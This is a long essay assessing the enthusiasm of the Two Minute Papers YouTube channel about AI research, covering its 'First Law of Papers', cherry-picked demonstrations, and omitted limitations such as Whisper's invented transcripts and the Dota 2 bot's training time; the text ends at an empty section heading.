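# Two Minute Papers' enthusiastic framing of AI progress and the criticism of it as hype

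## The channel and how its episodes are built

Two Minute Papers is a YouTube channel on which the computer graphics researcher Károly Zsolnai-Fehér presents new research papers on graphics, physical simulation and AI to a general audience. An episode lasts a few minutes and demonstrates one paper or new system. His tone is excited, and he once remarked on air that he is happy in every episode. In his best-known argument, the First Law of Papers, he tells viewers to look at where a method will be two papers from now. Some viewers enjoy the excitement, while others hear hype in it, meaning claims or impressions that go beyond the evidence.

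Zsolnai-Fehér's background is in rendering, the part of computer graphics that produces images of virtual scenes. TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, lists his doctoral work there as running from 2013 to 2019 under Michael Wimmer. His thesis, *Photorealistic material learning and synthesis* (2019), is on light transport simulation, in which a program follows millions of light rays through a scene to work out what it would look like. *Gaussian Material Synthesis* (Zsolnai-Fehér, Wonka and Wimmer, 2018) describes a system meant to spare artists the work of tuning materials such as glass by hand. The user scores some sample materials, the program learns the user's taste from the scores and recommends new ones, and a neural network replaces the slow renderer, predicting in real time what each material would look like. He also taught the university's master's course on rendering until 2019.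 He is therefore a specialist when an episode covers light and materials, but a well-informed reader of other people's work when it covers speech recognition or robots.

The channel dates from 2015. Zsolnai-Fehér, who now calls himself an independent scientist, describes it as "a small experiment to share my excitement about cutting-edge research" that grew into his job. He had tried a web series called *Science With Digressions* the winter before. *News* (2014), a running log on his website, records 5,000 subscribers in February 2016, a million views that May and two million in February 2017, with the views announced as "lectures given". These early figures are a poor guide to the channel's present reach. He says his viewers include students, practitioners at major laboratories and Nobel laureates. The series has also led to talks outside YouTube. In 2018 he briefed political decision makers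 on the state of AI at the European Political Strategy Centre, an EU policy body, and in 2019 he spoke at a NATO conference in Riga.

### Inside an episode

Take *Stable Diffusion Is Getting Outrageously Good!*, from 2022. Stable Diffusion is a model that turns a written description into a picture, and anyone could download both its code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Zsolnai-Fehér greets his "Fellow Scholars", gives the name of the series and his own, and within half a minute puts a question into the viewer's mouth: these tools are easy to use, but for whom? For everyone, he answers, because this one is free. Then he counts off ten things that people had already done with it. (The words of the episodes circulate as machine transcripts, which speech-recognition software produced and which garble names in particular. In this one the host comes out as "Dr. Karo Zone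 Fahir".)

The list runs from a searchable gallery of finished images, with thousands of hits for Napoleon cats, to a Lego build that the model redraws as a real object. He admits that the Lego pictures are "by no means perfect". The high point is number seven, in which someone has fed the model screenshots from old Sierra video games. He tells viewers to hold on to their papers, asks whether this can possibly work, and says "Oh wow!" as he shows the new pictures. He says "What a time to be alive!" less than twenty seconds later.

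An older method appears only at number nine, and he describes it without showing it fail. The task is texture synthesis, extending a patch of surface almost indefinitely without visible seams. He recalls that not many years ago this took a handcrafted algorithm, and in practice several, because each did well on different examples, whereas now one tool does it all. After the tenth item he asks viewers for their favourites and urges them to build something themselves. The sponsor message takes about 75 seconds, and the whole episode runs nearly eight minutes.

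He never explains how the model makes a picture, so a newcomer sees only the results. The video description links to the research paper, and he mentions having covered the subject before, so a regular viewer may have already heard the explanation.

Another episode from 2022, *Google's New AI Learns Table Tennis!*, is built around the robot's failures. The robot watches short stretches of a person playing, models how that person plays, and practises against the model in a computer simulation. On a real table, it more or less returns one ball and soon misses another. "This is not great", Zsolnai-Fehér concedes. The robot feeds the results back into the simulation, practises again, and repeats this until the simulation resembles the real game. He shows the previous version of the technique playing badly, tells viewers to hold on to their papers, and then shows the new version in a rally of 82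 hits.

He then raises an objection a careful reader would have, that the robot may have learned to play only this one opponent rather than table tennis in general. He answers with footage of a player it had not met, against whom the old version's rallies are short and the new version's are long. The story of the failing predecessor is useful because it gives viewers a baseline for judging whether 82 hits is a lot. In the sponsor's message that follows, he again tells viewers to hold on to their papers, this time for the hourly price of rented computing.

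Five years earlier the series could sound quite different. In episode 181, *Real-Time Noise Filtering For Light Simulations* (2017), Zsolnai-Fehér covers a subject he knows well and spends most of the episode explaining it. The number of light rays a rendering program computes for each pixel is called the "samples per pixel". An image with few samples is noisy, and computing enough for a clean one can take hours or days. The new method starts from video made with one sample per pixel, "as noisy as it gets", and estimates what the clean picture would look like.

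He says the noisy image takes under 10 milliseconds to make and around 10 more to clean. That comes to roughly 20 milliseconds a frame, or fifty frames a second, which is fast enough for him to call the result real-time. He also explains that the method separates the direct effect of the light sources from the indirect effect and cleans each on its own. It estimates how noisy each part of the image is, and the filter uses those estimates. Everything runs on the graphics card, without a neural network.

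All this takes about three minutes, with no sponsor. He says "Wow!", says the paper looks like magic, and recalls that he had only hoped to see photorealistic rendering in real time within his lifetime. But the excitement comes after the explanation, and a viewer who discounts it still learns the method's inputs, outputs and speed.

Some episodes from 2017 already relied on spectacle, so the channel did not simply decline from explanation then to spectacle in 2022. Zsolnai-Fehér opened episode 180, about the OpenAI program that beat a champion of the video game Dota 2, by announcing that it was time for some minds to be blown. OpenAI had not yet published a paper on the program, so he worked from videos and interviews. He repeatedly told viewers that it had trained for only 24 hours, and used the figure to answer people who might play down the result. He later added a note under the video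 saying that his sources had given both 24 hours and two weeks. In it, he linked to a discussion of how players had tricked the bot into losing, and apologised for the inaccuracies.

The 2022 episode on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, departs from the pattern in the opposite direction. In it, he goes through a chart of word error rates, explains that lower is better, and points out that Whisper made more errors than earlier systems on clean recordings but the fewest in heavy noise.

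The stock phrases changed between these episodes. Zsolnai-Fehér uses "hold on to your papers", "What a time to be alive" and "How cool is that?" in each of five episodes from 2022 (on Whisper, the image generator DALL-E 2, table tennis, Stable Diffusion and voice cloning). He uses none of the three in episodes 180 and 181, from 2017. The greeting and the sign-off, which thanks viewers for their "generous support", are the same in both years. The channel had passed 180 episodes by 2017, so a sample of seven is too small to show when he began using the phrases regularly or how often he left them out.

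### From "Simulating Breaking Glass" to "Broke My Brain"

The titles have changed more than the episodes. Those that Zsolnai-Fehér posted on his own site in 2015 mostly just name a subject: "Simulating Breaking Glass", "Hydrographic 3D Printing", "Artificial Neural Networks and Deep Learning". One title about fluid simulations, though, already had the word "Stunning" in it. In 2017 the noise-filtering title is just as plain, while the one next to it, "OpenAI's Bot Beats DOTA World Champion Dendi", reads like a sports headline. Both 2017 titles end with the name of the series and the episode number.

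The five titles from 2022 no longer include an episode number, and each has an exclamation mark. Four open with a company's name. They describe DALL-E 2 as having "Insane Capabilities" and NVIDIA's voice cloner as "Amazing". Even so, a viewer could tell from the titles that one video was about table tennis and another about copying a voice.

It is harder to tell the subject from two titles listed in *Dr. Károly Zsolnai-Fehér*, a page of machine-written video notes from April 2026: "NVIDIA's New AI Shouldn't Work…But It Does" and "NVIDIA's New AI Broke My Brain". Both videos are about robots, according to the notes, but the titles convey only the company's name and the host's astonishment. The notes are a weak source. They wrongly describe Zsolnai-Fehér as a prominent figure in robotics, and the titles are more trustworthy than the surrounding text only because each is listed with its video's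 web address. Two titles about one company's work are also a poor sample of a year's output, and the explanation in "Broke My Brain" could be as careful as the one in episode 181 despite its title.

### Complaints about the delivery

Criticism of how Zsolnai-Fehér talks appears mostly in scattered remarks in comment threads. These are individual reactions and do not measure what the audience as a whole thinks.

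The sharpest comes from an undated thread about his episode on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. One user had defended the channel as well established and good at explaining new techniques, and asked whether a critic had anything to say about the content. Another user answered that a negative reaction was understandable, because watching was like hearing "an overexcited sports commentator paraphrase the paper's abstract" and speculate about its impact without trying to explain it. The same person then made a concession. Regular viewers presumably value the channel for picking out significant papers and summarising them accurately, which a first-time viewer has no way of seeing. ("Presumably" is the commenter's word, so this is a guess about other people's reasons.)

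Whether his voice grates, as that remark complains, is a matter of taste, but the complaint that he doesn't explain the content can be checked against individual episodes. That second complaint fits the Stable Diffusion video well. It fits the table tennis video poorly, since he goes through the training loop step by step, and it does not fit the noise-filtering video at all.

People who like the channel notice the tone as well. In *We just turned down millions of dollars here is why*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, the poster recommends the channel as a really good source for current computer science research. The poster's one small criticism is that the coverage can come across as "a little overly positive and overly enthusiastic", even when people have good reason to worry about the company or institution behind the work. This criticism concerns what the enthusiasm leaves out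 as well as the tone.

A blogger's ranking from July 2020, *My tier list of interesting YouTube channels* (2020), is milder still. It places Two Minute Papers in the lowest of five tiers, but the blogger enjoys every channel on the list and calls that tier "Good quality stuff I like watching". The top tier is for people who make things themselves, and the blogger praises one of them for discussing failures as well as fabrication.

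Zsolnai-Fehér has joked about his voice, but the joke was about his accent, not the excitement the commenter complained about. In the Whisper episode, he says the ultimate test for a speech AI is himself "speaking with the crazy accent", and he reads his usual greeting to the model. It spells his name correctly on the first attempt but not on the second. He comes closer to addressing the charge of thin content in the statement quoted by the Tildes poster, where he explains why he has refused to sell the channel. He says that taking longer to make a more detailed video is a defect from a business point of view, and that he is now often the last to report on a paper because quality takes time. He defends his pace and thoroughness there but does not mention his delivery.

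The critics are right about the repetition, at least for 2022, when all five of those episodes used the same three exclamations. Regular viewers may well look forward to the catchphrases. But Zsolnai-Fehér told people to hold on to their papers for a robot's long rally, a cloned voice, some redrawn game screenshots and a discount on cloud computing. Because he used the phrase for all of these, it can't help viewers tell a large advance from a small one. They have to judge that from the explanation, which some of the episodes lack.

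## "Two more papers down the line": the argument and its record

Zsolnai-Fehér gives viewers one rule for judging a result, the First Law of Papers, which says that research is a process, so they should "look at where we will be two more papers down the line". He states it this way in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 Has Insane Capabilities!* (2022), which has a machine transcript on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models.

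DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, made pictures from written descriptions and could also produce variants of an existing picture. Zsolnai-Fehér ran four experiments with it on light transport, his own specialty.

He began with denoising, to see whether DALL-E 2's variant of a noisy rendering would show the same scene without the noise. Instead, it turned the noise into something like gold powder. With a less noisy image he got a clean picture, but some stray light he had wanted removed came back as texture on the object.

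He next tried caustics, the bright patterns that form where a curved surface focuses light. DALL-E 2 drew these well from text, including the heart shape that a ring casts on an open book. It did worse with volumetric caustics, where the focused light is visible in the space it passes through. The variants looked to him more like a laser experiment. For the third experiment, he asked for subsurface scattering, in which light enters a material such as skin or milk, bounces around inside and comes out again. The technical term didn't work, but a request for translucent objects with strong backlighting did.

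Finally, he fed in a small virtual world by the 3D artist Reynante Martinez. He found the variants incredibly good, though "not as good as the master himself", and then invoked the First Law. Two papers on, he said, "I can imagine that we will get comparable images."

He invoked the law at a similar point in an episode on face editing, also transcribed on Hugging Face. The program could not reproduce his face because its first step only approximated the original photograph. He explained this, described it as a tradeoff for the results, and told viewers to remember the law. In both episodes he is open about the flaw, but invoking the law encourages viewers to give it little weight.

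### What the argument assumes

The law works as an argument only if four things are true:

1. The method belongs to a line of papers on the same problem.
2. That line has been improving.
3. It will go on improving.
4. The remaining flaws are of a kind that more papers remove.

If they all hold, it is a mistake to write off a method because of what it gets wrong today. That is a useful reminder to anyone who would dismiss an idea because its first results are blurry.

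However, it is easier to see in hindsight which papers form a line of progress. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* describes how the first important neural image generators made better and better pictures but stayed unreliable and hard to train. Another approach, which a postdoctoral researcher had taken from physics, lay dormant until two graduate students made it work, and it led to DALL-E 2. Someone who had applied the First Law to the earlier generators would have correctly predicted that pictures would improve but misjudged which method would improve them.

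"Two papers" is also not a fixed length of time. In his episode on Google's Imagen Video, Zsolnai-Fehér counts from DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to Google's image generator Imagen in May and Imagen Video in October. By that count, two more papers took six months, although both came from another company and the second was on a different task. In a field where groups build robots, two papers can take years. If the improvement hasn't come, a defender of the forecast can always reply that the right two papers haven't appeared yet. A forecast can be refuted only if it gives a date, a measure and a score to reach, and "comparable images" gives none of these.

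Even steady improvement may not be enough. Suppose a method makes errors 20% of the time and each new paper removes 30% of the remaining errors. Two papers bring the rate down to 9.8%, roughly half of what it was, which seems to support the law. But if the job requires an error rate of 1%, getting there takes nine papers. That is four and a half years at one paper every six months, or eighteen years at one every two years. The first two papers remove about ten percentage points of error, while the next seven together remove about nine. Real lines of research need not follow this curve. A new idea can remove most of the errors at once, or progress can stop at 5%.

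Viewers also get a filtered sample, because a channel about new papers has much more reason to return to a subject when somebody publishes a better result than when nobody does. Zsolnai-Fehér recognizes a similar filter inside each project. Under his Third Law of Papers, which he had a cloned voice read out in the 2022 episode on voice synthesis, a bad researcher fails 100% of the time and a good one 99%, so viewers see 1% of the work. If whole lines of research fail at anything like that rate, the ones viewers remember are a poor guide to how the next one will turn out.

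### When the improvement is not real

In several fields, researchers have rechecked the reported results and found much less progress than the papers claimed. This casts doubt on the assumption that a line of research has been improving, which seems the safest of the four because each paper reports better numbers than the last.

Metric learning, which trains a program to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart, is a well-documented case. It is useful for searching by picture. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined four years of papers that had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, and found that many of the comparisons were unfair. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while its rivals had used the weaker GoogleNet. Even before metric learning, ResNet50's top match for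 a picture in a standard collection of bird photographs was correct 48.7% of the time, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. Most papers also tuned their methods on the test data, which is like revising from the exam paper. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned them all properly. Most then performed about equally well, and the researchers called the real gains over time "marginal at best".

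Something similar happened with recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) compared neural recommenders with simple methods that had been tuned. The simple methods could often beat six of the seven neural ones whose results could be reproduced, according to a summary in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A second analysis that year, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), calls most of the claimed advances "phantom progress".

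The problem has continued since those studies. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that reproducibility in the field has improved over the past decade, but that researchers still compare new models with badly tuned old ones. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), Ritzert used a language model to collect results from 885 peer-reviewed papers in graph machine learning, where programs learn from networks such as molecules. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. The exact figure is uncertain because his automatic system may have matched some results that aren't comparable.

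Ellington and colleagues checked deep learning papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and their sister journals. They had an AI model write a fairly simple competing method for each of 36 prediction tasks, with half an hour of running time and no graphics card. The competing method matched or beat the published one on 12 tasks. The published method did better on the other 24, though often only slightly.

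Large gains can mislead too. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), audits the largest improvements reported on twelve benchmarks, some of them 10 to 40 percentage points. These gains typically came from a quirk in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. A single sentence of instruction could reproduce them, and they disappeared once the scoring was fixed.

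This is a serious problem for the First Law when the evidence is a lead of a few points in a table, because viewers can't tell whether the older methods were tested fairly. It matters less when the improvement is visible, as when a video stops flickering or a robot returns balls it used to miss.

### Pictures and video after 2022

Pictures from Google's current image generator, Nano Banana, are visibly better than DALL-E 2's, so the direction of Zsolnai-Fehér's forecast was right. The general approach has also lasted. In a 2026 talk on the site AI Engineer, Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduces Nano Banana and the video model Veo, then explains diffusion, the technique of producing a picture by removing noise step by step, which Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 also used. A panel of artists would have to judge whether the images are now "comparable" with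 Martinez's scene, looking at that scene and a current model's variants without being told which is which.

Caustics show why good-looking pictures don't settle the matter. DALL-E 2 could already draw a heart-shaped caustic in 2022, yet *Generative AI model for Global Illumination effects*, an undated article on GPUOpen, the chip maker AMD's developer site, describes a diffusion model that AMD's researchers adapted specifically to generate them. They give the model information about the light, the geometry and the materials. The article also cites research on the trouble image generators have with shadows and reflections. It is easier to generate a convincing caustic than the one a particular ring would cast under a particular lamp. Further papers on text-to-image generation may never achieve that accuracy, because a written description doesn't contain the necessary information.

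The record for video is more dramatic. Imagen Video, from October 2022, made short 720p clips from text. Zsolnai-Fehér showed an elephant in a birthday hat walking under the sea, and pointed out that the picture still flickered and the tusks seemed to change over time (the transcript has "task"). A teddy bear got muddled up with the dishes it was washing, and a ship battle was too complicated for the model. He bet that in version 2 falling leaves would push the water as well as being pushed by it, and said he would not be surprised if it reached full HD. He said version 3 might even make a new *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, "who knows".

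Sixteen months later, in February 2024, OpenAI released examples from Sora, which could make a one-minute video from a text prompt. A lecturer in a class recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare called it stunning, citing the example of two surfers riding a tidal wave through an ornate historical hall. Progress had been very fast, and someone who dismissed text-to-video in 2022 because of the flicker would have been badly wrong. The specific forecasts are harder to judge because Sora came from another company and Google's own video model in 2026 is called Veo, so it isn't clear which release should count as "version 2". The bet about the leaves was also about physics, so a longer or sharper clip doesn't settle it.

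Better results also don't mean that people can use the system that produced them. In the Imagen Video episode, Zsolnai-Fehér said he wished he could get access to the system. Stable Diffusion, released the same year, was free to download, and people were using it within weeks, a difference unrelated to how many papers had come before.

### From friendly rallies to professional opponents

Progress in robot table tennis is easier to judge because the sport has an agreed way of measuring success, though Zsolnai-Fehér made no "two papers" forecast in his 2022 episode on it.

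In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained the robot in that episode to keep the ball in play with a cooperative partner, not to win. Five non-professionals each trained a version. The rallies averaged 22 hits and the longest reached 150, so the 82-hit rally in the episode was far longer than usual.

Two years later some of the same researchers, now at Google DeepMind, had a robot playing competitive matches. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues report that it won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced. In *HITTER* (2025), a humanoid robot kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person, although this was again a rally and not a match.

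Sony's robot Ace then went much further, winning three of five matches against elite players in April 2025, though it could not yet beat professionals, according to TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind*, which draws on Sony's paper in *Nature*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) dates Ace's first win over a professional to December 2025. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals and beat seven at least once. One was Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals in the team event and was once ranked fifth in the world. She thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

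This is the company's own account, and five of the nine sessions were internal ones without external umpires. But Ace also beat all four of the players it met with umpires present, including Hirano, so the main result doesn't depend on the internal sessions. (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, give the total as eight professionals beaten out of nine, possibly because one player appears twice in Sony's table.)

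In under four years, robots went from friendly rallies with amateurs to victories over professionals. If anything, the First Law understated this progress. But the progress also depended on hardware. The two Google robots used industrial arms mounted on rails, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues could not train a special skill for fast balls, partly because of the hardware. Mukai and colleagues write that no industrial robot on the market had the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals, so Sony built its own, with eight joints and a racket that reaches 22 metres per second. After that, Sony AI says, most of the improvement needed to beat professionals came from retraining, helped by stronger motors and lighter parts. More papers on learning could not have removed one of the earlier robots' flaws, because fixing it required a different machine.

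Hirano said that Ace would already be useful for training top players. A robot that could walk into a club and play is further off. The humanoids that competed at table tennis in Beijing in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and relied on ten mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

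In 2019 OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Zsolnai-Fehér's episode on it, transcribed on Hugging Face, covers its limitations, including success rates of about 60% on easier cubes and 20% on the hardest. He had "no doubt" that the hand would be significantly more reliable two papers later, then said "Make it one paper" because the work was OpenAI's.

That paper never came, because OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021 and put its effort elsewhere. There is no evidence that the hand's success rate had peaked, but a trend in past results would not reveal the risk that an organisation will change its plans. He was confident because the first steps in solving a problem are almost always the hardest. That may be true of getting from 0% to 60%, but a hand that people can rely on also needs the last few percent, which took most of the papers in the invented example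 above.

### The trend in general models

The broadest support for the law in 2026 comes from general-purpose AI models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has kept rising. People who expected the models' 2024 failures to last have repeatedly been wrong.

But the index tracks whichever general model is best at the time, and several of the world's richest companies are competing to build that model. If one stalls, another takes the lead and the index keeps rising. Progress on a robot hand or a fluid simulator, by contrast, may depend on a single group and a single grant. The index also can't show whether an image generator renders a caustic correctly, or whether a particular recommender beats a well-tuned simple one.

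Progress in general tools can end a specialist line of research, as when Stable Diffusion replaced handcrafted texture algorithms. Artists got better textures from the general model rather than from two more papers on the old algorithms.

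## Selected demonstrations and missing limitations

Any forecast about the next two papers starts from how well a method works today, which viewers judge from a handful of examples. Researchers choose which outputs to publish, and Zsolnai-Fehér chooses which papers to cover and how much of each to keep in the video. Even if every example is genuine, these choices can leave viewers with too high an opinion of the method.

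### What one good result is worth

If a hypothetical image generator gets a difficult request right one time in five, developers who run the request 16 times will have at least one success to publish about 97% of the time, because the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.8 to the power of 16, or about 3%. They will have three or more successes, enough to fill a row in the paper, about 65% of the time.

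A generator that succeeds nine times in ten would almost always give the developers a good picture too, so the published picture hardly helps a viewer tell a poor generator from a good one. It would be far more informative if the developers had committed to publishing their first attempt, because a good first picture is four and a half times as likely with the better generator (90% against 20%). These calculations assume the attempts are independent. More attempts won't help if a generator can never manage a certain request.

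Publishing the best of 16 attempts is fine if the aim is to show that something is possible. It becomes cherry-picking when the developers don't say how many they tried or how typical the result is. The rally in the table tennis episode was real, for example, but Zsolnai-Fehér did not mention that it was far longer than the robot's average.

His choice of papers is also selective, though it doesn't simply favour famous work. In an episode on simulating forests, transcribed on Hugging Face, he says the 2019 paper it covers had only 20 citations. He says he started the channel because almost nobody hears about the amazing papers he finds. But a paper that reports a modest gain, or finds that an older method works just as well, is unlikely to count as amazing.

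He does tell viewers, in his Third Law of Papers, that they don't see most failures. The law's 99% failure rate is a maxim, not a measurement, but the geneticist Francis Collins has given a similar estimate. Collins told the Academy of Achievement that he knows no scientist who succeeds in more than about one experiment in ten, and that maybe a tenth of those successes add to knowledge, or about 1% of all experiments. *What physics papers don't tell you* (2026), in *Nature Physics*, argues that conventional publications systematically omit failed experiments.

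But the Third Law is about how often research attempts fail, and viewers also need to know how often a finished system works. A team might fail 99 times and then build a system that works every time, or succeed at once with a system that works one time in five. Viewers can't tell from the law which kind of system produced the picture on the screen.

### The Whisper episode and its source

In the 2022 episode on Whisper, Zsolnai-Fehér reads the charts carefully but leaves out much of what a user would need to know. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the model on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They measured its transcription by word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript, so three mistakes in a 100-word passage make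 3%.

His account of how Whisper compared with earlier systems on clean and noisy recordings matches the paper, but some of what he omits favours the model. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection that all 14 of the other systems in that test had trained on and Whisper had not. He does not mention one of the paper's central results, that Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average across other collections than a model that equalled it on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

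He asks whether Whisper is as good as a human and answers that it can be, "Kind of." The hedge is fair, given how Whisper did when Radford and colleagues compared it with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings. The best service, which used people with computer assistance, had an error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's, and the purely human services beat Whisper by a fraction of a point. But he doesn't say that the comparison used only 25 recordings, and about ten seconds later he drops the hedge and marvels at an AI that "transcribes as well as a professional human does".

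He also mentions none of these problems, all of which Radford and colleagues describe:

- Whisper sometimes wrote a transcript that had nothing to do with the audio, a failure that researchers call hallucination.
- It could get stuck repeating the same words, or miss the first or last few words of a segment.
- Its accuracy was "still quite poor on many languages", and most languages had less than 1,000 hours of training audio.
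- It could take in only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so longer recordings needed a set of workarounds, which reduced the errors without removing them.

These problems affect the uses he recommends. He presents the 96 languages besides English as a bonus. To show what Whisper is good for, he searches the transcript of a 90-minute podcast interview, although the paper warns that the stubborn errors occur particularly in long recordings. At least one of his demonstrations also seems to come from the developer, since the speaker in the French clip is describing Whisper itself. The nine-minute episode had room for a brief warning that Whisper sometimes writes sentences nobody said, but he doesn't give one.

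### Sentences nobody said

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's Whisper transcription service invented text. They ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for passages that differed and checked them by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about egg wash.

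They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful because the text described violence, included made-up relationships or illnesses, or suggested a false authority, for instance with a web address. After one speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a comparison group without it. Whisper invented text more often for people whose speech had longer silences, so the 1.4% rate can't be assumed to apply to podcasts or lectures. The method would also miss an invented sentence if Whisper produced the same one both times.

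Such sentences can have almost no effect on word error rate. Ten invented words in a 9,000-word transcript, about an hour of talk, add roughly a tenth of a percentage point, whether they are harmless or put a false diagnosis in a patient's notes. The charts in the episode gave viewers no hint of the problem. It became more widely known in October 2024, when Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers.

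Whisper still hallucinates text in 2026, though researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that the model remains widely used and still outputs a sentence when the audio contains no speech. Developers also train other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can carry over to them. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that one such model, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

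How often Whisper produces text for audio without speech depends heavily on the test. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that large-v3, a later version of Whisper, did so for 40.3% of inputs. The text was often a repeated acknowledgement, a subtitle-style phrase or a note of applause, according to a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). On another set of recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% for the same version. They reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it processed the sound, which made it slightly less accurate on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of over 80% without that loss of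 accuracy.

Some newer systems have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech rather than on OpenAI's Whisper model, tested four of them on noise. Those systems wrote text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own system. These tests are deliberately hard, and a clear recording of speech is much less likely to trigger the problem.

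Zsolnai-Fehér ended his episode by imagining what Whisper would do "just a couple more papers down the line". He had not told viewers about this flaw, so they could not have known to check whether later papers fixed it.

### The Dota 2 bot: 24 hours or two weeks

Zsolnai-Fehér had a full paper to work from for Whisper, but not for his 2017 episode on OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. People normally play the game in teams of five. Near the start, he explained that the bot played only one against one, with several elements of the game switched off. He also said it had learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and OpenAI later gave the same account of its training.

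The host of Two Minute Papers repeatedly gave the training time of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot as 24 hours. But at the tournament where the bot won, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it had needed about two weeks to reach the level it showed there, according to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) adds that the system took a month to go from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals.

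Even a correct number of hours would have been weak evidence of fast learning, because a program can play many games at once. OpenAI's later system for five-player teams played 180 years of games every day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*. Zsolnai-Fehér acknowledged that 24 hours meant a "stupendous" number of games, but he still called it "nothing" in training time. He also too quickly dismissed the objection that a computer wins because it reacts almost instantly and can perform thousands of actions a second. He replied that the bot performed about as many actions per minute as a person, but he didn't address its reaction time.

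In his note under the video, he linked to a Reddit thread. According to its URL, players had defeated the bots at least 50 times. He also promised to remember the episode the next time something came out without a research paper. The note is a proper correction, but someone who only watched the video would have heard "24 hours" four times and never seen the note.

A more cautious account was possible at the time. Before OpenAI had released many details, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot could play only one character against a copy of that character. His rule of thumb for demonstrations and papers was that "if something isn't mentioned or shown, it isn't proven to work yet". He added that this was not a criticism of the work.

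Zsolnai-Fehér said that one could call the result no big deal because the full game is far more complex, or one could say that "the rest is only a matter of time". He leaned towards the optimistic view and bet that the five-a-side results would be even more surprising.

At the 2018 world championships, OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, lost to both professional teams it faced. James reports in *Watch pro Dota 2 players take on an AI team* that in 2019 it won its first two matches against OG, the reigning world champions. The forecast was therefore broadly right, although it had no date and the system lost its first big public test.

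Irpan, the more cautious commentator, had written that current approaches couldn't solve Dota 2 and that it would take new ideas. OpenAI instead scaled up an existing learning method, running it on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. NVIDIA quotes the team as saying this showed that long-term planning was possible "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". Zsolnai-Fehér had a better sense than Irpan of where the work was going, though his account of what OpenAI had already shown was less reliable.

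### Does he accept results uncritically?

"Uncritical" is too strong a word for these episodes, which date from 2017 to 2022. He pointed out where older systems outperformed Whisper, and he publicly corrected the Dota 2 episode. A defender could add that an episode of a few minutes can't cover a whole paper, and that viewers can find the paper through the description.

The link under Two Minute Papers' Whisper video that is labelled as the paper leads to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI concedes there that Whisper does not beat models specialised in LibriSpeech, but viewers still have to go on to the paper for the full list of limitations.

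His own tests, such as those with DALL-E 2 and with photographs of himself, are better evidence because the developers didn't choose the input. But he can test only the systems he has access to. Reading his greeting to Whisper twice was also very unlikely to reveal a fault that affects about 1% of recordings.

Viewers depend on him to pass on what the researchers found about rare faults like that. In the episode on OpenAI's robot hand, transcribed on Hugging Face, he gave its success rates and explained that handling a Rubik's cube and solving it are separate problems, so viewers could tell what the hand had achieved. In the Whisper episode, he passed on the error rates but not the warning about invented text.

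## Enthusiasm, hype and the incentives of AI communicators

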